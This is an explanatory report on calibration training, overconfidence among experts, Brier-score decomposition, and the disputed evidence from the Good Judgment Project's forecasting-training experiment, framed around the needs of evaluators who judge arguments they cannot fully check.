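# Calibration training and considering the opposite as debiasing methods for expert evaluators

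## What problem are these methods meant to solve, and how is success measured?

Debiasing means trying to reduce predictable errors in human judgment. Two of the better-known methods, calibration training and considering the opposite, are meant to reduce overconfidence, the tendency to be surer of one's answers than one's accuracy warrants. In calibration training, people practise stating their confidence as a number and then see how often they were right. Considering the opposite means thinking of reasons why one's current judgment could be wrong. Researchers have tried both methods on students, volunteers and working professionals, often together with short courses in probabilistic reasoning.

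These methods matter to expert evaluators, people with domain knowledge who judge whether a claim, forecast, diagnosis or argument is right. They can seldom check everything. An intelligence analyst usually cannot question the source behind a report. A reviewer of a long technical argument, whether written by a person or an AI system, may have to accept or reject the whole argument after verifying a few steps and taking the rest on trust.

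A reviewer who is 60% sure will probably keep checking or ask a colleague, while one who is 95% sure will sign off. If reviewers who feel 95% sure are right only 60% of the time, they will approve bad arguments that nobody checks again. Confidence can also grow without any gain in accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment, published by Oskamp in 1965, in which psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses as they read more of a patient's life history, but their accuracy did not keep pace. A detailed, fluent but mistaken argument could have the same effect on an evaluator, though Oskamp's case histories were not written to mislead anyone.

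### How well experts know what they know

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person assigns 80% confidence to each of many claims, 80% of them prove true. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, apply the same idea to ranges, so that nine in ten of the ranges an expert gives with 90% confidence should contain the true value. People are overconfident when their average confidence exceeds the share of answers they get right, and underconfident when it falls short. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow.

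*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public record of security professionals' probability judgments. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly all of them students at four advanced military colleges. In a typical item, they estimated the chances that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, a gap of 33 percentage points. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. The officials therefore erred more by believing false statements than by doubting true ones, which is the worse error for anyone whose job is to decide whether to accept an argument.

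All nineteen groups in the survey were overconfident, about as overconfident as 775 members of the public whom an earlier team had recruited online to answer one of the same questionnaires. But the officials answered quickly, and Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition, which is only one part of a considered official assessment.

Company finance chiefs do no better on a question close to their work. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,300 executive forecasts of the US stock market's return, each with a range that the executive thought 80% likely to contain the result. The ranges contained it 36% of the time. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the series and found that the figure fell to 24% after mid-2011. The executives' ranges were far too narrow, averaging 14.3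 percentage points when the historical record implied 40.6. Their forecasts had no bias in direction, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%.

Everyone who answers the same quarterly survey is forecasting the same outcome, so they can all be wrong together, as all 280 respondents were in early 2008. The hit rates are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the thousands of forecasts suggest. This problem affects the widths of the forecast ranges much less, because they do not depend on how any one year turned out. Only 3.5% of the responses had a range as wide as the historical one.

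Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of political experts as a book in 2005. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said the main finding was that events his experts predicted with 90% confidence happened roughly 70% of the time. Medical experts also appear to be overconfident. Kelly and Mandel's list of groups that earlier researchers found overconfident includes clinicians making diagnoses and oncologists predicting whether clinical trials would succeed.

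Some experts do give reliable probabilities. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that American weather forecasters could do so for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Kelly and Mandel add experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors, and point out that all three groups get timely feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. Moore and colleagues note that Tetlock's experts had no such feedback, no reward for accuracy, and no training in using probabilities.

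Prompt feedback is plausibly part of the explanation, but not all of it. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, asked amateur bridge players in a tournament to estimate, after the bidding, the chance that the declaring side would make its contract. The amateurs were poorly calibrated even though they soon saw the result of each hand, and paying them for accuracy made no difference. The finance chiefs also learned their results, though only after a year. Boutros and colleagues found that those whose range had missed widened the next one by about 2 percentage points, but by a ninth miss they had stopped widening it. The finance chiefs who began with the worst calibration adjusted least. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people revise their beliefs rationally but start out so convinced that each surprise moves them only a little.

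Some experts are underconfident instead. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the internal reports of fifteen Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, but their probabilities were somewhat closer to 50% than their accuracy justified. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in a larger set of 2,013 forecasts, which the analysts had expressed in words such as "likely".

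Several differences may explain why the Canadian analysts were underconfident and Friedman's officials overconfident. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly always right has little room to be overconfident, as an article in the magazine Policy Options points out. Accountability may also have played a part. The Canadian analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager and to sceptical readers in government, and they were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policy. The groups also differed in who chose the questions. The analysts decided which forecasts their reports would contain, and a fair number were too vague to score, whereas Friedman's officials had to answer the questions they were given.

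The choice of questions matters more than most calibration studies acknowledge. The philosopher Kevin Dorst illustrates this with a hypothetical test in Dorst (2020), *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*. If a perfectly rational person is calibrated on a set of claims and a tester secretly removes the true ones, none of the remaining claims they hold with 80% confidence will be true. They will look wildly overconfident without having reasoned badly. Dorst argues that a gap between confidence and accuracy is evidence of irrationality only where a rational person would have shown no gap, and that studies of real-world questions seldom establish this. He does not say that psychologists rig their tests as in the example. He defends the argument again in Dorst (2023), *Being Rational and Being Wrong*.

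Whether the officials were irrational matters little for the practical problem, because a government that treats their 90% confidence as a 90% chance of being right will still go wrong. Dorst's point that calibration depends on both the person and the set of questions does still apply. A reviewer with an excellent calibration record on routine submissions may have a poor one on submissions chosen because they are convincing.

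### The Brier score

To compare people, or the same people before and after training, researchers need a single number for the accuracy of probability judgments. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. In its original form it adds up that squared distance over every possible outcome, with an outcome counting as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on an event (and so 25% on its not happening). The event happens. The score is

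(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

For a yes-or-no question the two terms are always equal, so many researchers keep only one. The score then runs from 0 to 1, and the forecaster in the example gets 0.0625. Both versions are common, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge a score by a factor of two. Forecasting tournaments have used the original scale. Friedman, and Mandel and Barnes, use the 0-to-1 scale, as do the calculations below.

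The squaring has a useful consequence: nobody can expect to gain by shading a forecast. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability p but reports f. Their expected score works out as

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Evaluators cannot control the first part of their expected score. The second part is zero when they report exactly what they believe, and it grows the further their report is from that belief, in either direction. Someone who believes 75% but says 95% to sound decisive worsens their expected score from about 0.19 to about 0.23. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

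A good average score can have several sources, and it helps to take it apart. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that all the 10% forecasts go together, all the 25% forecasts, and so on. Write N for the total number of forecasts, nₖ for the number in group k, fₖ for the probability stated in that group, oₖ for the share of events in the group that happened, and o for the share that happened overall. Then, as Mandel and Barnes (2014) set it out,

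average Brier score = o(1 − o) − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)².

The first term, o(1 − o), is the uncertainty of the questions. It is largest when half the events happen, and the forecaster can't influence it. The middle term is discrimination, which some writers call resolution, and it measures how much the frequency of events differs between groups. It is subtracted because more discrimination lowers the score. The last term is calibration error, the squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often they were right.

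For the Canadian analysts, the questions' inherent uncertainty was 0.240, discrimination was 0.182 and calibration error was 0.016, so the formula gives a score of 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. This excellent score came almost entirely from their ability to distinguish what would happen from what would not, and their underconfidence worsened it very little.

### Why calibration alone is not enough

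A perfectly calibrated person can still be useless. Collins calls such a person a fence sitter in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of course notes on Tetlock's book. Suppose three evaluators judge 100 arguments, of which 60 are sound. The first knows only the overall proportion and gives every argument a 60% chance of being sound. The second can sort the arguments into a better half, where 40 of 50 are sound, and a worse half, where 20 of 50 are, and gives them chances of 80% and 40%. The third sorts them the same way but is certain of every judgment, and gives them chances of 100% and 0%.

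| Evaluator | Inherent uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Says 80% or 40% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Says 100% or 0% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The fence sitter has no calibration error but cannot tell a sound argument from an unsound one. The certain evaluator has some ability to tell them apart, but gets the worst score of the three because overconfidence lowers the score by more than this ability raises it.

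Friedman found roughly this pattern among his officials. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so their answers carried some information. But their average score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 a person would get by answering 50% to every question. Sixty-eight percent of them scored worse than 0.250, and 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain in all their answers.

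A training course that only made everyone less sure would look like a success with Friedman's officials, but it would make the Canadian analysts worse. A drop in average overconfidence therefore can't show whether a method only lowers confidence or improves people's sense of when they are right. Telling the two apart requires measuring discrimination or testing the method on people who were not overconfident to begin with.

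The difference between calibration and discrimination also matters because arithmetic can repair calibration after the fact but can't supply discrimination. Mandel and Barnes (2014) pushed the Canadian forecasts towards the extremes by a fixed rule, so that a 75% became a 90% and a 90% became a 100%. The typical gap between stated and actual frequency shrank from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, without the analysts having to learn anything. They rightly warn other organisations against copying the rule without first studying their own forecasters, since it would have made the calibration of Friedman's officials much worse. No such rule can help an evaluator who gives the same 80% to a sound argument and a convincing but unsound one, because any adjustment to the 80% will change both equally.

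Calibration still matters, because evaluators have to know when to stop checking, and the people who rely on their verdicts have to know how far to trust them. Mandel and Barnes (2014) judge that in intelligence work overconfidence will usually do more harm than underconfidence. An underconfident forecast withholds some information from the reader, while an overconfident one gives false assurance. Overconfidence also seems worse when someone must decide whether to accept an argument they cannot fully check, although an evaluator who never commits to a judgment is harmful too.

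### Four families of remedy

Attempts at debiasing fall into four broad groups. The one that takes the least effort is to warn people about biases, for example by telling them how common overconfidence is. On the whole this has also been the least effective, probably because knowing that a bias exists does not help people notice when it is affecting them. Still, officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes did better on Friedman's survey than those who had not. Their reading material was much more specific than a general warning, since it included a graph of their own profession's errors and plain advice to be less certain.

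Another family of methods teaches evaluators a procedure to use when making a judgment. For example, they can start from how often similar events have happened before, or make the same estimate twice and average the results. Considering the opposite belongs in this family because it gives evaluators a specific task, writing down why their judgment might be wrong, rather than only encouraging an attitude, as a warning does.

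The third family is feedback. Researchers may tell people the right answers or show them how their stated confidence compares with how often they are right, and the two can have different effects. The last family changes the format of the problem instead of trying to change the person. For example, many people reason better about "8 out of 100 patients" than about "8%", and a diagram that shows one group nested inside another can prevent errors that people tend to make when they read a paragraph of percentages.

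Short courses in probabilistic reasoning belong partly to each of the first two families. The Good Judgment Project, a research team's entry in a US government forecasting tournament, gave participants an hour or less of training that warned them about common biases and taught them procedures such as starting from past frequencies. Commercial calibration courses combine even more methods. The one that Kelly and Mandel studied takes three to four hours. It explains overconfidence, teaches participants to quantify their uncertainty by comparing bets, tells them to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why, and gives them their results after every practice test. Because considering the opposite is only one part of the course, comparing participants' scores before and after cannot show which part caused any improvement.

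## How much did a one-hour course improve forecasters' accuracy?

The best evidence on short courses in probabilistic reasoning comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. Five university-based teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events. Moore and colleagues report that one team, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than its rivals that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

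In one of its experiments, the team gave randomly selected volunteers up to an hour of training, and reported that they went on to forecast roughly 10% more accurately than volunteers who had none. Two other groups later reanalysed the data and argue that the training may not have improved anyone's ability to forecast, because the scores also depended on which questions people chose and how long they waited before answering.

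### How the experiment worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. The volunteers were recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Most were American (76%) and male (83%), with an average age of 36. All had a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. They did not need professional experience in intelligence or foreign affairs, but all took about two hours of psychological and political tests before they could start.

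The first year began with 2,246 people, of whom 653 traded in a prediction market and 1,593 stated probabilities directly. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,593 to a course in probabilistic reasoning, a rival course in thinking through scenarios, or no course. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25. Randomly assigning the courses should have made the groups alike at the start in talent, knowledge and enthusiasm.

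Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. They might estimate the chance that Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, or that Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. A forecast stood until the forecaster changed it or the question closed, and the forecaster's score on each question was the average of their daily Brier scores, which could range from 0 to 2.

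Forecasters chose which questions to answer, answered at any time while a question was open, and revised their forecasts as often as they wished. Those who answered enough questions received $150 to $250 a year regardless of their accuracy, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training experiment through all four years. They counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, reasoning that anyone who attempted fewer had missed the threshold for payment and probably had not taken the task seriously. They also compared each score with the average for the same question, because people had answered different questions and some were much harder than others.

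### What the course taught

The first version of the probability course took about 45 minutes online and included questions throughout to check understanding. Forecasters could go back to it at any time during the year. Its main lessons formed the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases.

Using a comparison class means starting from how often similar things have happened before. Chang and colleagues give the example of American intelligence agencies, which claimed with high confidence in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, about 13% of the world's countries and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An analyst who started from 17% would have had to justify any higher estimate. Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s was a good reason for a much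 higher one, but Chang and colleagues found no record that the agencies had considered a starting rate.

Forecasters also learned to extend past trends with caution, to average several estimates (other people's or their own) so that some errors would cancel out, and to use statistical models where they could find them. Moore and colleagues note that the section on biases covered excessive caution as well as overconfidence. The course also explained the difference between calibration and discrimination.

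The rival scenario course used the acronym QUEST: question views, use plausible best-case and worst-case scenarios, explore assumptions, consider several assumptions, and take heed of biases. Forecasters learned to imagine more possible futures, work out what might cause each one, and check that their probabilities for competing outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. Intelligence agencies already trained their analysts in much the same way, so the comparison partly tested existing practice.

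In year 2 the team merged the two courses, and in year 3 it expanded the result into CHAMPS KNOW. The new course kept comparison classes and models. The other letters of CHAMPS stood for hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts when news arrived, doing post-mortems on past forecasts, and selecting the right questions to answer. KNOW added some political science: know the power players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards such as accidents.

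The year 3 course encouraged people to look for subjects on which they had an advantage over other forecasters. In year 4 the team replaced this with advice on how much effort to put into each question. Trained forecasters were therefore learning how to choose questions as well as how to answer them, which matters for the later dispute because the untrained group had no such help.

### The gains from year to year

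Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters had better average scores than untrained ones in all four years. Lower scores are better.

| Year and course | Untrained forecasters | Their average score | Trained forecasters | Their average score | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenarios | 152 | 0.42 | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
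| Year 2, combined | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3, CHAMPS KNOW | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4, CHAMPS KNOW | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues give the range as 6 to 11% in their abstract, and a later review, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023), repeats it, but the figure for year 2 is 12%. The text for year 4 also swaps the labels of the two groups, which makes the untrained forecasters appear to have done better. The table must be right, because 119 of that year's untrained forecasters were newcomers, so the group of 102 can't be the untrained one.

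The differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If training did nothing, a gap as large as the one in year 1 or 2 would arise in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments, and a gap as large as the one in year 3 or 4 in between two and three in a hundred. But the four years were not separate experiments, because returning forecasters stayed in their previous group. They made up three quarters of the year 2 sample and half of the year 3 sample. Year 4 comes closest to a fresh test, since 207 of its 233 forecasters were new.

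The gains among newcomers alone were 10% in year 2, 3% in year 3 and 7% in year 4. None of these is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the groups were small, with only 98 newcomers in year 2. Everyone in year 1 was also a newcomer, and the four years together suggest a gain of perhaps 7 or 8% for first-time forecasters, though this estimate is quite uncertain. Returning forecasters gained more, 13% in year 2 and 9% in year 3. They may have benefited from a second round of training, or the people who gained most from the course may have been more likely to return.

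### How big is a 10% gain?

A percentage improvement in a Brier score is hard to picture. Take someone who always gives 70% to the outcome that happens. On a yes-or-no question their score is

(1 − 0.70)² + (0 − 0.30)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

A forecaster who gives the right outcome a probability of 70% on every question gets a Brier score of 2(1 − 0.7)² = 0.18, where lower is better. A 10% better score is 0.162, which requires a probability of about 71.5%. So a 10% improvement is equivalent to moving one and a half percentage points closer to the truth on every question.

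The tournament's forecasters scored much worse than 0.18. In year 1, the untrained group scored 0.42, which is what someone would get by always giving about 54% to the right outcome. The trained group's 0.38 corresponds to about 56%. Actual scores, however, combine good forecasts with large mistakes. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 when it is right and 1.62 when it is wrong. For someone who answers 50 questions with an average score of 0.42, a 10% improvement lowers the year's total by about 2.1 points, not much more than the 1.62 points from a single wrong 90% forecast.

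The same improvement looks larger when measured against guessing. Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50. The untrained forecasters beat that score by 0.08 and the trained ones by 0.12, a margin 1.5 times as large. The comparison is rough because some questions had more than two possible answers, and guessing scores worse than 0.50 on those.

The two groups' scores also overlapped heavily. If scores followed a bell curve, the spreads Chang and colleagues report imply that a randomly picked trained forecaster would have beaten a randomly picked untrained one about 63% of the time in year 1, 66% in year 2, and a little under 60% in the last two years, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Training, mental ability, motivation and the number of revisions per question together accounted for only 10 to 20% of the variation in people's accuracy.

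Choosing the best forecasters made a much bigger difference than training people. After year 1, the researchers put the top 60 forecasters, about 2% of the total, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. In year 2, Mellers and colleagues found that these teams scored 0.25 on forecasts made in a question's first week, compared with 0.42 for trained and 0.46 for untrained people working alone.

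Still, the course took less than an hour and cost almost nothing per additional person. It helped people who were already well educated, and after year 1 the benefit did not depend on their scores on tests of numeracy and reasoning. Chang and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound on what longer training could achieve.

### Weak points in the comparison

Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. Chang and colleagues excluded everyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer, so their comparison depended partly on what people did after the course. In year 1, this left 152 untrained forecasters and two trained groups of 119 and 113. If the groups began at about the same size, the exclusion removed a larger share of the trained forecasters, and those who remained may have been unusually committed.

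This probably does not explain much of the gain. In year 2 the groups were almost equal in size (194 and 205), and the reported gain was the largest of the four. Mellers and colleagues, who included nearly everyone who had stated probabilities, also found that training helped in both years. If anything, their year 2 comparison understated the course's effect, because some people in the untrained group had taken the scenario course the year before.

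The untrained group took no course at all, and this problem is harder to dismiss. People who have just taken a course may try harder because they feel more is expected of them. A dummy course of the same length would have shown how much of the gain came from this extra effort. The scenario course is the closest substitute, and among Chang and colleagues' forecasters it worked as well as the probability course, although the two had little in common. Perhaps both contained good advice, or perhaps almost any serious lesson about forecasting would have helped. In Mellers and colleagues' larger analysis, which included people working in teams, the probability course worked slightly better.

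Training also did less for people who had colleagues to talk to. In year 2, Mellers and colleagues found that untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else. In ordinary teams, trained members scored slightly worse than untrained members in a question's first week (0.40 against 0.38, where lower is better), better in the middle (0.28 against 0.32) and the same at the end. An organisation whose experts already discuss their judgments may therefore gain less from such a course than the headline figures.

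### Better judgment, or better questions and timing?

The most serious challenge is that forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data from the first two years and concluded that the effects of training and teamwork on forecasting ability shrank, disappeared or, in some cases, reversed once they controlled for factors such as question choice and timing.

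Forecasting becomes easier as a deadline approaches because more is already known. In year 1, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and a better 0.31 on those made in its last. The scoring also favoured people who joined late. As Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Individual foresight*, a person's score on a question covered only the days after their first forecast, so someone who joined in the final week was not scored on the harder early period.

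A course could produce the entire reported 10% improvement in accuracy without improving anyone's judgment, only by teaching people to wait before forecasting. Suppose untrained forecasters make half their forecasts in the first week and half in the last, and their scores average 0.375. If trained forecasters were no better at either stage but made four fifths of their forecasts in the last week, their scores would average 0.336, which is about 10% better.

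Forecasters' choice of questions can also distort their scores. Some questions are very easy, such as whether a stable government will fall within a month. Comparing each score with the average on the same question removes most of the advantage of choosing easy ones. But that average depends on who else chose to answer, so an ordinary forecaster looks good on a question that mainly attracted weak forecasters.

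To deal with problems like these, Hauenstein and colleagues used item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists developed for marking examinations. Two students who both get 80% are not equally able if one of them sat a much harder paper. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance that a student answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the student's ability and d is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher it is 73%. A computer estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the whole pattern of answers, so a student gets more credit for succeeding where other able students failed.

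Forecasts are probabilities, so they cannot simply be marked right or wrong. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) adapted item response theory (IRT) by building in proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, and tried it on the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. Hauenstein and colleagues' model includes two more hidden traits besides forecasting ability, which are a person's habits in choosing questions and in timing forecasts. If trained people tended to answer easier questions or to answer later, the model attributes the resulting advantage to those habits and only the rest to ability. The estimated effect of training can then shrink to nothing, or become negative if trained people did less well than their choice of questions and timing would predict.

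Hauenstein and colleagues also found that these strategic habits help distinguish superforecasters from other forecasters, so it is hard to tell how much of the superforecasters' success came from better foresight and how much from tournament strategy.

Schuler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training using a different scoring method. They analyzed all four years of data, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Their preferred rule penalizes errors more as the deadline approaches, on the reasoning that a mistake is more revealing when the answer has become easy to see. By this measure, they write, training and teamwork may not improve foresight.

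Schuler and colleagues' choice of rule is debatable because it gives the least weight to early forecasts, which matter most to a government that wants warning of a coup. They prefer the rule partly because superforecasters do especially well on it, but the Good Judgment Project had picked the superforecasters by their ordinary Brier scores, the measure that Schuler and colleagues want to replace. Their result still shows that the benefit of training depends on how one scores the forecasts, which would be less likely if the benefit were large.

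### The case for the original finding

Mellers and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism in their 2014 paper. They found that training still predicted accuracy in both years after they controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. They also compared forecasts made at the same stage of a question. Among people working alone, those with probability training scored about 9% better than those without training in the first week in both years, and 6 to 8% better in the last week. If training had only taught people to wait, these gaps should have been close to zero. However, the comparisons are fairly crude, and the averages don't adjust for which questions people chose.

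The reanalysis is also open to a statistical objection. Forecasters chose their questions and timing after the training, so the training may have changed those choices, and adjusting for them can give misleading results. For example, if shrewd people wait for more news whether or not they take the course, and the course persuades some less shrewd people to wait too, then the trained people who waited are a mixed group being compared with a uniformly shrewd one. The course would look harmful even if it made nobody worse. The finding that training sometimes reduced ability is therefore weak evidence of real harm. The same objection applies to Mellers and colleagues' adjustment for timing.

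Mellers's more basic reply, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, is that choosing questions and deciding when to answer them are "not bugs but features or skills that accurate forecasters must have". Someone who recognises which questions they can answer and waits until the evidence is good enough is a better forecaster than someone who does neither.

Members of the Good Judgment Project had been interested for some time in how forecasters choose questions. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers, Mellers and Tetlock (2017) asked whether good and bad forecasters choose differently and whether those choices could help to identify the good ones.

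Experiments with beginners give little evidence that forecasters can improve their accuracy by choosing their questions. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, asked 270 people recruited online to forecast three questions each. Some were assigned their questions, while others picked from menus of 5, 10, 15 or 25. People with larger menus reported knowing more about their topics, but they were no more accurate. These were novices who made only three forecasts each, and the study could have missed a small effect, so practised forecasters might still choose well. The result also slightly supports the original finding. If free choice does not improve scores, trained forecasters probably did not owe their advantage to picking easy questions, and timing becomes the more plausible explanation.

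Whether Mellers's reply succeeds depends on who will use the result. An organisation that lets its analysts choose what to predict and when to predict it should want them to choose well, and a course that improved those choices would be worth having. A reviewer who is given a particular argument to assess by a deadline can't swap the argument for an easier one or wait for events to settle the matter, so the useful figure for that reviewer is the gain in accuracy with questions and timing held fixed. That gain could be close to the 9% that Mellers and colleagues found in the first week, but the reanalyses make it hard to rule out zero.

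### The proposed joint experiment

Mellers has proposed settling the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. All forecasters would answer the same questions within the same period, so nobody could gain by choosing questions or waiting to answer. The researchers would again vary who received training and who worked in a team. If trained people still did better, the course must have improved their judgment; if not, the gains in the original tournament probably came from strategy.

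The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists the study among its funded proposals. No results appear to have come out by December 2026.

Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side conceding. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 of them. Most often, both sides understood the problem better afterward, but neither had clearly won. That could easily happen here, for instance if training helped people who work alone but not people in teams, and there are already hints of this in the year 2 scores.

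## What did the course change in the way people forecast?

Whatever the true size of the gain, people who took the Good Judgment Project's course forecast differently afterwards from people who had not. The differences offer clues to how the course worked, but the team never tested its principles separately. It built the course to win a tournament and put every promising idea into the same hour of training.

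### Starting from past frequencies

In year 4 the team gave trained forecasters ten tick boxes, one for each letter of CHAMPS KNOW, and asked them, whenever they explained a forecast, to tick the principles they had used. The forecasters wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one principle for 69% of them. The team then compared the scores associated with each principle, again adjusting for question difficulty.

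Explanations marked with comparison classes, statistical models or choosing the right level of effort were associated with better scores than unmarked ones. When the team analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes were still associated with better scores. Post-mortems and considering other perspectives were associated with worse scores, and the rest of the political science lessons showed no benefit.

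The year 2 course taught comparison classes with a question about Saudi Arabia: would the House of Saud still rule on 1 March 2013? Someone who knows little about the country may be tempted to say 50%. But the family had ruled for 80 years, and the course put the chance of such a long-lived autocracy surviving another year at about 90%. The king was ill, so the next step was to ask how much his death would matter. Suppose he had a 25% chance of dying in that time, and the regime had a 20% chance of collapsing if he died and a 10% chance if he lived. The overall chance of collapse was then

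0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125.

The news lowered the forecast chance of survival from 90% to 87.5%, though it might have alarmed someone who had no starting rate.

The tick boxes can't show that using comparison classes improved anyone's forecasts. People mostly write post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong, so the bad score probably led them to tick that box. People who are good with numbers may tick "comparison classes" more often and also forecast better for other reasons. A tick records how someone justified a forecast to others, which may not be how they reached it. The untrained forecasters had no boxes to tick, so nobody knows how often they started from past frequencies on their own.

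Comparison classes probably do not account for all of the improvement, since the scenario course worked just as well without including them.

### Returning to the question

In some years, trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question, which the team called targeted practice. The team used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the training effect came from this practice. They estimated how much training raised the number of forecasts and how much extra forecasts improved scores among people with the same training, then multiplied the two estimates.

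In year 1, the number of forecasts people made accounted for roughly a sixth of the gap between trained and untrained forecasters. The estimate for year 3 was similar, but the link between training and the number of forecasts fell just short of statistical significance. Years 2 and 4 gave no reliable result. The team's summary describes three of the four years as supportive, which seems generous.

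The benefit attributed to practice may also have come from fresher news, which people who returned often were using whether or not they were becoming more skilful. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, found evidence for this explanation among 515 forecasters who worked alone. Those who updated often were no more accurate than others in their first forecast on a question, but they were much more accurate in their last. Experience from earlier years did not significantly improve scores, and Moore and colleagues found that forecasters with one, two and three years in the tournament were about equally well calibrated. A reviewer judging a single, unchanging argument has no news to keep up with, so this part of the benefit may not carry over.

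The course does not seem to have worked by making people put in more hours. In year 4, trained forecasters spent 3.7 hours a week forecasting and explaining their forecasts, and untrained forecasters spent 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes it less likely that trained people did better only because they felt more was expected of them, though they could have worked harder during those hours.

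### Smaller changes of mind

Atanasov and colleagues also measured how far people moved when they revised a forecast. Someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has moved 20 and then 36 percentage points, an average of 28. The typical forecaster in the study made one forecast and one revision per question, and the average revision was 20 points. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, made about five forecasts per question and revised by an average of 11 points.

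People who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.29 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent ones. Most of that difference came from discrimination, and about a seventh came from calibration.

On average, trained forecasters made 12% smaller revisions than untrained forecasters. They also revised about 15% more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. In a mediation analysis, revision size accounted for 29% of the training effect (plausible range 9 to 55%), and revision frequency accounted for 17%, with a range that included zero.

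If anything, people revised their forecasts too little in response to news, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they should make smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved accuracy by 0.3%.

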